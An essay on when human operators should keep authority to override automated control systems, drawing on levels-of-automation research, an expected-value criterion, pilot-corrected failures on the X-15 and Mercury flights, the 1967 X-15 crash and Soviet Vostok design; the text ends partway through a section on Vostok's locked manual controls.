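# When human operators should keep control authority over capable automated systems

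## What control authority means and when a human override pays

Control authority is the recognised power to decide what a system does next, including the power to take that decision away from another party. On a crewed spacecraft, who holds it can become an urgent question within seconds. If a thruster sticks open and the craft starts to roll, the flight computer, an astronaut or a ground controller has to decide whether to close the valve, switch to a backup thruster, or wait in case the sensor reading is false.

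Since the first crewed flights in 1961, spacecraft have been able to fly much of their missions automatically, and engineers have argued about what the crew should be able to override. An override is a person's action that cancels, blocks or replaces what the automation is doing or about to do. People now have the same argument about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Spaceflight has the longer record, and its designers had to decide what the crew could override and build that into the hardware before each flight.

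### Four powers in one word

The word "control" covers at least four powers. The first three are starting an action, carrying it out (by moving a thruster's valve, for example) and stopping it once it is under way. The fourth is deciding who holds the other three, through a mode switch, a flight rule or a line of software. NASA defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and command flight path or attitude directly. This lets astronauts start and carry out manoeuvres, but the definition doesn't specify whether a computer may take the controls back.

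Some aircraft computers may do that. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how such a system works. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond hard enough, it takes control and flies the escape itself. The pilot starts, stops and carries out nearly everything on a normal flight, but the computer has the power to reassign all of it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the designers limited this power by ranking "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that the computer acts only after a human pilot would have acted. By then, the paper reports, the system had saved 13 pilots.

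People can also hold one of these powers while lacking another that they need. Inagaki recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the pilot accidentally commanded a go-around, which aborts the landing and makes the aircraft climb, and then decided to land anyway. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, and pushed the nose down by hand. The autopilot's control law treated his push as a disturbance and applied a stronger command to climb, and he pushed harder. He could move the controls throughout, but he could not stop the automation without completing the cancellation procedure.

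A common shorthand describes a person's position relative to the decision loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. Hobbs and Li consider this suitable when decisions are far apart in time, as in planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This makes more sense when approval would come too slowly. With a human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance, for instance because regular communication is impossible.

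The shorthand is useful, but it can make a design seem to give people more control than it does. An astronaut who has a stop button but only half a second to use it is formally on the loop, but in practice can only watch.

### Levels of automation, and levels of what

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people and computers should divide control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out a finer scale of ten levels of automation, which became a standard reference. The table paraphrases the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces and applies each level to the stuck thruster.

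| Level | What the computer does | With the stuck thruster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole job | The astronaut notices the roll and closes the valve |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A display lists every valve and backup thruster |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The display shows two workable responses |
| 4 | Suggests one | The display recommends closing one valve |
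| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The valve closes when the astronaut presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve closes after five seconds unless the astronaut objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The valve closes and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The crew learns of it by asking |
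| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The crew may never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The crew has no part in the matter |

The human is in the loop at level 5 and out of it at level 10. Final human authority ends between levels 5 and 6, according to Inagaki. Level 6 still offers a veto, but the veto expires, so its value depends on the person's chance of using it in time.

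Nobody has found a level of automation that is best in general. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant and compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 finished the work soonest on average, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) examined nearly forty failures in aviation, shipping, industry and medicine. The failures occurred at different levels, and no level guaranteed safety. They also observed that switching the automation off in an emergency had sometimes led to disaster because the person's recovery was wrong or too slow, but so had leaving it on.

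One problem with a single number is that it doesn't show which tasks the machine performs. A computer may gather all the data and decide nothing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the thruster case, these are reading the pressure sensors, working out which thruster has failed, choosing to close its valve, and closing it. Airliners already use different levels for different functions. Their collision-avoidance system detects the other aircraft, predicts the conflict and instructs the pilots to climb, but it cannot control the aircraft.

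A committee of the US National Research Council used the same division for air traffic control. It concluded that computers could and should do most of the gathering and analysis, while human controllers should keep most of the decisions. This is often a safe compromise, but gathering and analysis also affect what people can decide. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off, when the aircraft's systems hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time has passed. There are good reasons to spare pilots an alarm at that moment, but the designer who wrote the rule has decided what the crew can respond to.

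It is also not obvious that people should always keep the last function, acting. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted at once to a terrain warning and applied full thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes were still out. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes would have been consistent with the pilots' latest intention.

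### Missile builders and pilots

Spaceflight brought together two engineering traditions, one that automated control by default and one that gave it to a pilot. *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight* (Mindell, 2006) traces the first to the American ballistic missiles of the 1950s, the Air Force's Atlas and the Navy's Polaris. A missile has no pilot, so its builders had to automate everything in flight. They called their discipline systems engineering and modeled the guidance, electronics, ground equipment and people mathematically as interacting parts of one system. The second tradition was aviation, which had trusted a skilled human with control since the Wright brothers. Its experts on human control were the test pilots, who judged how well an aircraft's handling suited the person flying it and whose opinions counted as research data. They founded a professional society in 1955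 and spent the rest of the decade discussing what a pilot's role should be.

Test pilots increasingly had engineering training, and aviation had used automatic pilots for decades, so Mindell warns against casting the pilots as daredevils in their dispute with engineers. But missile builders had produced a fleet of weapons with no pilots at all, and the pilots could see what that implied for their profession. Arguments about safety were also arguments about jobs and prestige, which is a reason to settle them by some means other than asking either side.

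### The expected-value comparison

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. For each arrangement, they multiplied the loss or benefit from each possible outcome by its probability and added the results, then chose the arrangement with the better total. Applying the criterion requires the rates at which the person and the machine miss real failures and raise false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the probability that a failure occurs.

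The same reasoning adapts to a slightly different question, whether to give a person an override over automation that will be there anyway. It takes six quantities:

- p is the chance that the automation is wrong on a given occasion.
- d is the chance that the person detects and corrects the error in time.
- f is the chance that the person overrides an action that was correct.
- L1 is the loss from an automation error that nobody corrects.
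- L2 is the loss from a mistaken override.
- c is the cost of keeping a person ready, in training, equipment and attention.

With the automation alone, the expected loss is p·L1. An override reduces this to p·(1 − d)·L1, because the person catches a share d of the errors, so the saving is p·d·L1. Against that stand the mistaken overrides, which cost (1 − p)·f·L2, and the readiness cost c. The override pays when

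**p·d·L1 > (1 − p)·f·L2 + c**

As an invented example, suppose that an astronaut catches 80% of the computer's thruster errors (d = 0.8) and wrongly overrides 2 in every 1,000 correct actions (f = 0.002), and that an uncaught error and a wrong override each do 100 units of harm. If the computer is wrong once in 100 occasions (p = 0.01), the override prevents 0.8 units of harm per occasion and causes about 0.2 plus c, so it is clearly worthwhile unless c is large. If the computer is a hundred times more reliable (p = 0.0001), the override prevents only 0.008 units but still causes about 0.2, because the astronaut makes as many mistaken overrides as before. The same astronaut now does net harm. Ignoring c, the override breaks even when p is about 0.0025, or one error in 400 occasions.

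Better automation therefore weakens the case for an override if other things are equal, but they often aren't, and the two losses matter most here. Closing the valve of a healthy thruster may waste some fuel and delay docking, while ignoring a stuck one may kill the crew. If L2 is 1 instead of 100 and the computer is just as reliable, the gain is still 0.008, but the expected loss from mistaken overrides is only 0.002, so the override is again worth keeping as long as c stays below about 0.006. Without c, the break-even point moves to about one error in 40,000 occasions. A power to stop something can be worth keeping even over very good automation when stopping is safe and loses little, but the person needs to be right far more often when the override itself can destroy the vehicle.

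Designers are most likely to misjudge the quantity d. Curry and Gai, whose work MITRE summarises in a review of research on failure detection, split the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. All three steps have to succeed. A person with a 0.93 probability of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones, has about a 0.8 probability of completing all three. The probabilities multiply, so one weak step lowers the overall probability.

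The person may also tend to make errors on the same occasions as the machine. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a human and an automated monitor watching partly correlated, noisy signals, and shows that the alarm threshold that is best for the automated monitor alone is not best for the two together. For the thruster, d therefore has to be the astronaut's success rate on only the occasions when the computer has gone wrong. If a faulty pressure sensor has misled the computer and the astronaut is looking at the same sensor, a good record in ordinary training is little evidence that d is high.

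Worse, d may fall as the automation improves, which evidence from aircraft and simulators can test. Sheridan and Nadler point out that watching a very reliable machine brings a person little benefit until after it has failed. According to a design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively and need meaningful tasks to remain able to respond. Such tasks cost money, so spending less on readiness (c) lowers the chance of a rescue (d). In the first invented case, with the computer wrong once in a hundred occasions and both losses at 100, a fall in d from 0.8 to 0.2 eliminates the whole benefit even before c is subtracted.

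The best holder of authority can also change within a single manoeuvre. Inagaki analysed an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run. Below a speed called V1, the standard rule is to stop; from V1 onwards, it is to take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to act. Inagaki's model compares expected losses and allows for false alerts and hesitant pilots. He proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation. Showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" saves the pilot a step of interpretation, but in experiments with Takae and Moray, Inagaki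 found that a better display alone did not produce decisions as accurate as those made when authority moved between pilot and computer.

This result conflicts with the principle, held by many human factors specialists, that the human operator must remain the final authority at all times. Their case has some force, because computers fail too, and someone then has to monitor the machine that decides who is in charge. Inagaki replies, borrowing from the engineer William Rouse, that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it.

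The comparison also requires numbers that are hard to get. Sheridan and Nadler note that people tend to treat very small probabilities as all alike, even when one is a thousand times another, and p for a well-tested spacecraft computer may well be that small. Some reasons for keeping a person in charge are not about expected losses. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. They require that people understand how a system makes its decisions, can intervene effectively, and can be held accountable for the outcome. Understanding and effective intervention are roughly what d measures. The inequality has no term for accountability, so a designer who keeps a person in charge for that reason has to defend the choice separately, including any extra losses it brings.

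## The X-15 and Mercury: counting the failures that pilots corrected (1959–1967)

Whether a human override is worth having depends on how often the automation fails and how often a person corrects the failure. In 1961 hardly anyone had counted either for a craft that flew to the edge of space. Robert Nagel of the US Air Force Flight Test Center tried to in a paper published in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961). Nagel thought much of the dispute over whether spacecraft needed a pilot rested on intuition.

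The X-15 was a single-seat, rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US military flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and a height of 67 miles. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot ran the engine for little more than a minute, then glided down to land on a dry lake bed. By 1 November 1961, the X-15 had gone up 76 times. It was released on 44 of those flights and carried home on 30 others because the launch did not go ahead. The remaining two were planned without a release.

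### Replaying 44 flights on paper

Nagel collected status reports, pilots' reports, failure records and engineers' notebooks, and listed every malfunction, however small. He then worked out what each malfunction would have led to in three hypothetical versions of the X-15: one with a pilot but no redundancy, one with redundancy but a simple autopilot instead of a pilot, and one with neither a pilot nor redundancy. He defined redundancy to include duplicate systems, emergency equipment and fail-safe devices such as relief valves on the propellant tanks.

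Some of his rules favoured the machine. He gave the pilot no credit for noticing a problem that somebody else would certainly have caught, and he assumed that the imaginary autopilot never broke down. He counted an incident as a fraction if it involved a lot of guesswork.

The table gives his results for the 44 free flights. The last column assumes that every flight got as far as launch.

| Version of the X-15 | Extra launches called off | Successful missions | Aircraft lost after launch |
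|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and redundancy (the real one) | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Pilot only | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Redundancy only | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 12 | 19 | 19 |

The 19 losses in the bottom row are too many, because on six of those flights another problem on the way up would have made the crew cancel the launch from the B-52. Without a pilot and backups, then, 13 aircraft would have been destroyed, and there would have been 24 fewer successful missions. People sometimes quote 13 as the number of the first 44 flights that would have failed, but that is only the number of crashes.

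Hoey's *X-15 Contributions to the X-30* reports a later version of the same study, covering 47 free flights through 15 January 1962. With neither a pilot nor redundancy, there would have been 11 more aborts and 15 lost aircraft. The three additional flights can explain the rise from 13 losses to 15 but not the fall from 12 aborts to 11, so somebody must have reclassified at least one of the earlier flights. The change is small, but it shows that each entry depended on an engineer's judgement.

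Spencer (1992) points out in *X-15 reliability experience* that there were only three X-15s, so the programme could not have lost 15. The study treated each flight as if the previous one had landed safely. In a real programme, the engineers would have fixed some faults after the first crash, or run out of aircraft by the third. Nagel thought repeat failures would have been likely, because the cause of a fault is hard to find in wreckage.

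### Why the pilot and the backups needed each other

Neither the pilot nor redundancy saved many aircraft alone. Of the 19 aircraft in the table that survived trouble after launch, 13 needed both, five were saved by the pilot without a backup, and one was saved by redundancy without the pilot. Without backups, 14 would have been lost (1 + 13), and without a pilot, 18 would have been lost (5 + 13).

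According to Hoey, a pilot needs "some alternate course available in order to be effective". If an auxiliary power unit fails, for example, the pilot can rely on the second one. The X-15's stability augmentation system, which damped out unwanted motion, had no backup. Joseph Walker, an X-15 pilot, told the 1961 conference that the pilots had asked for a duplicate system and had not got it. Without roll and yaw damping, the aircraft was extremely hard to control at high angles of attack, so the planners allowed only flights from which a pilot could recover if the system failed, which limited how high the X-15 could go.

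Before a redundant automatic system can switch to a backup, a designer has to decide which failures it should look for and what it should do about each. Hoey cites a failure that few designers would have planned for, a nose wheel that comes down at four and a half times the speed of sound. Spencer adds that this happened to an X-15, and that the pilot landed unhurt with minor damage to the aircraft.

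Failures also came in combinations. Nagel counted 47 incidents on the 25 flights that had any trouble, and each needed the pilot, a backup or both. Designers could rarely provide for more than one failure at a time because there are so many possible combinations. A machine with 20 critical parts has 20 possible single failures but 190 possible pairs, and the right response to a pair may differ from the right response to either failure alone. A person can work out the response when the failures happen. Holleman, in *Piloting Performance During the Boost of the X-15 Airplane to High Altitude*, reports that pilots completed their flight plans on two flights when the engine did not light at the first attempt and on several when displays failed.

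Nagel also counted the missions lost because of pilots and backup systems. They were at least one reason for the abort on 16 of the 30 aborted flights. Backup systems alone were responsible on 11, the pilot alone on three, and both on two. A backup can cause an abort because it is one more thing that can break before launch. On ten of the 16 flights, another problem would probably have stopped or spoiled the mission anyway, so the net loss from pilots and backups was six missions, compared with 24 gained.

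People could also cancel a flight unnecessarily. In the same NASA volume, James Love and John Palmer describe a flight on which the pilot of a chase aircraft reported hydrogen peroxide flowing from a drain on the X-15. The crew shut down the auxiliary power unit and tried to restart it too early. They then felt what they described as serious vibrations and cancelled the flight. Somebody had misidentified the drain, and the fluid was a harmless trickle of liquid oxygen. The vibration was probably rough air. In the expected-value comparison, this was a mistaken override that lost one mission. Nobody was hurt, because an X-15 still attached to its B-52 is fairly safe.

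Boeing did a similar study in reverse on its Bomarc, a ramjet-powered interceptor missile with no pilot and little redundancy. Of its first 60 flights, 43% succeeded, and Boeing's analysts estimated that a pilot and X-15-style backups would have raised this to 97%. The X-15 itself succeeded on 98% of its flights, and Nagel estimated that it would have succeeded on 43% with neither a pilot nor backups. Nagel took the match as support for using the method on other vehicles. Hoey reports, however, that the two groups had worked out their ground rules together, which weakens that support because shared rules can produce shared errors. Still, the Bomarc's 43% was an actual record. It shows that an early vehicle with neither pilot nor backups could fail more than half the time, although an interceptor missile differs from a research aircraft in many other ways.

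### Mercury: automatic by default

The X-15 had a pilot from the beginning, and engineers added automation where he needed help. The designers of Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, instead built a spacecraft that could complete a normal mission with nobody touching the controls. Boynton (1964) explains in *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures* that they made most of the critical systems automatic because little was known about what a person could do in space. (Their Soviet counterparts went further and locked the controls of Vostok.) Mercury's relays, timers and switches separated the craft from its rocket, fired the retrorockets that brought it out of orbit, and took it through reentry.

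A panel of lights showed the astronaut whether each major event had happened on time, and a button beside each light let him start the event himself. He could sometimes also stop the automatic system from doing something dangerous, such as jettisoning the retrorockets before they had fired.

Most of the trouble came from attitude control, which keeps the craft pointing in the right direction. A spacecraft that fires its retrorockets while pointing the wrong way will land in the wrong place or may stay in orbit. Mercury had four modes for controlling attitude:

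- In automatic mode, gyroscopes and horizon scanners measured the craft's attitude, and electronics fired the thrusters to correct it.
- In fly-by-wire mode, the astronaut moved a hand controller, which sent electrical signals to the same thrusters.
- In rate command mode, he chose how fast the craft should turn, and electronics maintained that rate using a separate set of thrusters.
- In manual proportional mode, the hand controller opened the valves of the separate set through a mechanical linkage, so it worked even without electricity.

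Each set of thrusters had its own fuel and pressure supplies. The astronaut could use both sets at once, for example by letting the autopilot hold pitch and roll while he steered in yaw, the left-right direction. NASA removed the rate command mode for the last flight because it was heavy and used too much fuel.

The crew did not have all this at the start. *Machine-Rating the Men*, a chapter of NASA's history of Mercury, recounts how engineers added the fly-by-wire and rate command modes during 1959, along with handles and pull rings that duplicated nearly every automatic function. They did so mainly because equipment kept failing on the ground. The life-support system, for instance, had still not passed a 28-hour test by the end of January 1960. By the middle of that year, according to the chapter, the developers had lost much of their faith in automatic systems and were coming to think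 that training people well might be simpler than making the machinery faultless.

The astronauts also had some influence. All seven were test pilots, and each was responsible for part of the engineering. Virgil Grissom studied the attitude controls, and John Glenn worked on the cockpit layout. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, from the same history, says these assignments had some direct effect on the redesign of the suit, cockpit, hatch and windows. The astronauts ended up with more than 120 controls. In a 1961 paper, their training officer, Robert Voas, insisted that the astronaut was "not a mere passenger, but an active controller of the vehicle".

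Voas's side also had data from McDonnell, which built the spacecraft. Its engineers put every probable failure on punch cards and worked out how an astronaut would learn of each one. More than a third would not have shown up on any instrument or warning light, but a person on board might have noticed an odd sight, sound, smell or vibration. This is a strong argument for having someone there. But as many as 18 different failures could produce the same signs, so the astronaut might know something was wrong without knowing what to do about it.

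### The six flights that reached orbit

Boynton, who worked at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, reviewed all six orbital Mercury flights, starting with MA-4 (MA stands for Mercury-Atlas, the spacecraft and its rocket). Two carried no astronaut, so he estimated what a pilot would have done.

| Flight | Main faults | What the pilot did, or could have done | Likely outcome without a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
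| MA-4, September 1961, no crew | Two small thrusters failed and a gyroscope wire came loose | Could have steered by hand to save fuel | Completed its one planned orbit, but lacked fuel for the three that Mercury was designed to fly |
| MA-5, November 1961, a chimpanzee | One small thruster failed | Could have steered by hand to save fuel | Controllers ended the flight after two of three orbits |
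| MA-6, February 1962, John Glenn | Four small thrusters failed; a faulty switch indicated that the heat shield might be loose | Steered by hand; kept the retrorocket pack on during reentry to hold the shield in place | An early end for lack of fuel; the shield was in fact secure |
| MA-7, May 1962, Scott Carpenter | A horizon scanner gave false readings | Steered by hand, bypassed the attitude check and fired the retrorockets | A landing about 50 nautical miles too far on, or no firing at all |
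| MA-8, October 1962, Walter Schirra | A blockage in the suit's cooling valve | Adjusted the valve | An early end because of the heat, unless the ground or a machine could adjust the valve |
| MA-9, May 1963, Gordon Cooper | Short circuits disabled automatic control and the attitude display | Steered and fired the retrorockets by hand | Two or three more days in orbit, longer than the life-support supplies would last |

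The thruster failures on the first three flights come closest here to an experiment. Small thrusters normally kept the craft within narrow limits. When one failed, the craft drifted past those limits and the automatic system fired the large thrusters, which burned fuel quickly. When this happened on MA-5, controllers brought the craft down an orbit early to make sure it had enough fuel for the return. It happened again on MA-6, with more thrusters out, but Glenn switched to manual proportional mode and completed all three orbits. This comparison covers only two flights, but both outcomes were observed rather than estimated.

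A warning on Glenn's flight indicated that his heat shield was loose. If it had been, the automatic sequence would have killed him by jettisoning the retrorocket pack that was holding it on. Overriding the sequence was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, but it shouldn't count as a rescue, because the shield was secure and he would have survived either way. Glenn's small drogue parachute also opened too early. Exhaustive tests never established why, so NASA had astronauts deploy it by hand on later flights.

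### Carpenter's landing

MA-7 is the flight on which the pilot's contribution is most open to dispute. The scanner that measured pitch, the up-down angle of the nose, had an error that kept changing. Carpenter had a very full flight plan, and neither he nor the ground controllers clearly recognised the problem until late in the flight. By then he had little time to analyse it, and he had to control the spacecraft by hand while it fired its retrorockets.

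Carpenter could not trust his attitude display either. The scanner corrected the gyroscopes that drove it, so it had the same error as the autopilot, and he had to compare it with the view through the window. During the countdown he checked whether the automatic system was still faulty, saw that the pitch was badly wrong, and corrected it quickly. While doing this he let the craft swing in yaw, which is the hardest direction to judge from a window. Radar showed a yaw error of about 27 degrees when the retrorockets began to fire. He noticed and corrected it before they finished, and his average errors in pitch and roll were close to zero, but the yaw error was the main reason he landed about 250 nautical miles beyond the target.

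Boynton estimated that an automatic firing would have missed by only about 50. On accuracy alone, the machine would have won easily.

But the automatic firing might never have happened. A safety circuit blocked the retrorockets unless the craft's attitude was within set limits, and it took its readings from the same faulty source. Because the error kept changing, the readings might or might not have come within the limits at some point. A command from the ground had to pass the same check, and only the pilot had a switch to bypass it. Without him, the craft could have stayed in orbit until the thin upper atmosphere slowed it down days later, after the air and electricity had run out. Few people would have accepted even a one-in-a-hundred chance of that for the sake of 200 miles.

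Boynton's argument is persuasive, but it depends partly on the designers' choice to put the bypass switch in the cockpit and give the ground no equivalent. If they had let controllers bypass the check by radio, an empty spacecraft could have fired its retrorockets on command, though probably somewhat off target. Carpenter was indispensable on that flight because the designers had given only him the authority to act.

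In his summary, Boynton also gives the pilot more credit than he does in his analysis. He writes that the landing error would "undoubtedly" have been much greater without the pilot. His estimate of 50 nautical miles contradicts this, unless the retrorockets had failed to fire at the right time.

### Cooper's last orbits

MA-9 is a clearer case. Cooper's first 18 of 22 planned orbits went mostly as intended. On the nineteenth, a signal indicated that deceleration had reached a twentieth of Earth's gravity, which normally marks the start of reentry, but he was still in orbit. If the signal was right, the automatic control system had switched to its reentry mode and could not hold the craft steady while the retrorockets fired.

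Cooper then lost alternating-current power. The main inverter, which converted direct current from the batteries, shut down. The spacecraft switched automatically to a standby inverter, which shut down too. The power loss also disabled the reentry mode and the gyroscope-driven attitude displays. Cooper controlled the retrofire and reentry by hand and landed about four miles from the recovery ship.

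Engineers later found that moisture had got into the electronics of the automatic control system and caused short circuits. One had closed the relay that signalled reentry. The short circuits had also overloaded the power supply, which is why the standby inverter did not help. On MA-4, vibration had broken an inverter during launch, and an automatic switch to the standby unit had solved the problem. Switching works if the inverter is the faulty part, but on MA-9 the fault was in the equipment drawing power from it, so the automatic switch connected a good inverter to the same fault. This is a clear example of Hoey's point about switching logic.

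Cooper survived because the spacecraft had both a pilot and an independent way for him to control it. Without a manual override, it would never have reached the right attitude, and the safety circuit would have prevented the retrorockets from firing.

### How far to trust the counts

Both counts came from insiders. Nagel worked at the Air Force centre that helped to fly the X-15, and Boynton at the NASA centre that ran Mercury. Each found that his programme had been right to rely on a pilot. Nagel took more precautions against his own preferences, but he sounds pleased with the result when he concludes that the flights had "demonstrated resounding net benefits".

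A more serious problem is that nearly all the failures in the comparison are hypothetical. Nagel's X-15 without a pilot was the real X-15 with parts taken out and a simple autopilot put in. Engineers designing an uncrewed research aircraft would have added sensors, radio commands and automatic backups to do the pilot's monitoring. Boynton concedes that on MA-8, a valve adjustable from the ground or by an automatic device would have worked as well as Schirra did. He replies that such equipment is heavy and complicated, which was surely true in many cases with the technology of 1964. But this only makes the pilot the lighter and simpler solution at the time, and that can change as technology improves.

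The hardware was also very unreliable by later standards. Something needed correcting on 25 of the X-15's first 44 free flights. Love and Palmer mention a critical pressure switch that passed all of the supplier's tests, but which mechanics then replaced "by the dozen". When hardware fails this often, even a fairly error-prone pilot would do more good than harm. The counts are therefore strong evidence for having pilots in the vehicles of 1961, but much weaker evidence about a vehicle that fails a hundred times less often.

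Forty-seven flights are also too few to show how bad a pilot's own mistakes could be, since the X-15's one fatal accident came on its 191st flight.

### The loss of Michael Adams

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to about 260,000 feet with a full programme of experiments. This aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. Control surfaces have much less effect in thin air than in thick air, so the system continually adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved them in response to the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion. It also engaged the small thrusters that steered the aircraft at high altitude. The system had only two lasting failures in that aircraft's 65 flights.

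*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the accident almost second by second. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required the equipment to pass environmental tests, since it was not considered critical to flight. Twenty-one seconds later, Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. With the lights still on, he switched his main attitude display to a precision mode and began the manoeuvres for his experiments. He rocked the wings further than planned, and the aircraft began to drift slowly in yaw to the right. He then lost his pitch and roll dampers.

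About three minutes into the flight, he took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick on his left. The display used one instrument for both its normal and precision modes, and he seems to have responded as if it were in normal mode. He did not correct the yaw. At 10:33:39 he radioed that the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he radioed that he was in a spin.

He came out of the spin after three turns, and the aircraft went into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. Engineers call this a limit cycle, in which each correction overshoots and causes another. They already knew that the system tended to do this near maximum gain. The oscillation overloaded the structure, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

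Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he took the left stick, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Like the airliner pilot at Nagoya, Adams had taken the controls without disengaging the automation, a step that was easy to miss under a very heavy workload. His instruments made the situation worse, because he had no reliable backup source of information at high altitude once his flight-data computer had malfunctioned. Carpenter, by contrast, had been able to compare a false display with the view from his window.

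People have argued ever since about how much of this was his fault. The Air Force and NASA board that investigated the crash judged that he had confused the roll and yaw indications, possibly because of distraction, a misread display or vertigo. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, re-examined the crash to settle questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed and how they had interacted with the people involved. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), using reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the control system, attribute the accident to interactions between systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments, though he may have become disoriented afterwards.

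The accident hardly changes Nagel's numerical result. Even if Adams was entirely to blame, pilot error destroyed one aircraft in 199 flights, whereas an estimated 15 would have crashed in the first 47 without a pilot and backups. But the counts record only whether the pilot corrected a fault. They don't account for faults that mislead him, or for automation that keeps counteracting his inputs after he has taken over.

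They also largely leave out the people on the ground, who could have called off the flight, a simpler override than any Adams had. The controllers saw their telemetry become erratic a minute after launch and acknowledged his reports of the warning lights and the lost dampers, but they kept telling him that he looked good. Two seconds after he reported the spin, the controller was still asking him to see to his experiment and camera. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had called it off at the earlier signs.

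The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended installing one and screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. NASA went further and gave the controllers an attitude indicator that showed in real time which way the aircraft was pointing.

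## Soviet spacecraft: automatic control first, the crew as backup (1961–1997)

Vostok, the spacecraft that took Yuri Gagarin around the Earth in April 1961, had four switches on its control panel, while Mercury had 56. Like Mercury, Vostok was automatic by default, but in an emergency a cosmonaut could only orient the craft and fire the retrorocket by hand. In *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, the historian Gerovitch examines three popular explanations for this difference and thinks none of them is conclusive.

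Spacecraft designers usually explain the Soviet preference for automatic control by weight. Vostok's rocket could lift about 4.5 tonnes into orbit when the Americans could manage 1.8 at most, so Soviet engineers could carry duplicate sets of automatic equipment. But they could have used the spare capacity for better manual controls. They admitted that their suppliers' equipment was so unreliable that they needed the extra sets just to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Later, in the secret programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, weight did force designers to give the crew more to do, because the Soviet lander could weigh only about a third as much as Apollo's.

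The designers' backgrounds don't explain the Soviet reliance on automatic control very well, although cosmonauts tended to blame it on "artillerymen", meaning rocket engineers who had never had a person on board. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had started out building gliders, and two of his deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. Mikhail Tikhonravov, a rocket designer, wanted to make Vostok's controls completely manual. Ponomareva (1998), who had trained as a cosmonaut, writes in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* that the Soviet and American designers began from the same premises about what a person in orbit should do.

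The last of the three explanations is fear of what weightlessness would do to the mind. The fear was real, but the leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted Gagarin to have more tasks, while Korolev wanted him to look at the instruments and touch nothing. Nine days before the flight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked whether a cosmonaut would stay mentally stable in orbit, and Korolev gave his personal assurance.

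Gerovitch adds a fourth explanation, that the spacecraft also had to work as a spy satellite. In 1958 Korolev's design bureau was choosing between an automatic reconnaissance satellite and a piloted spacecraft. The military, its main customer, had more use for the satellite. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led the group that wanted a pilot, promised that his craft could also fly without a crew and bring back a whole set of cameras, which meant it had to be fully automatic. He submitted the design as a satellite. Some officials questioned why it had a voice radio, but he got approval.

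The order of the work supports this account, since the bureau finished the automatic control system by early 1960 and only then started on the manual one. According to Gerovitch, the manual system's main purpose was to reassure the cosmonaut that he could save himself if everything else failed. The spy satellite explains why the automation came first, but not why the designers then added so few switches. Doubts about people probably did influence that choice.

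### The code in the envelope

The engineers also locked the manual controls, in case Gagarin became irrational and tried to take over from an automatic system that was working properly. He would have to enter a three-digit code before he could steer.

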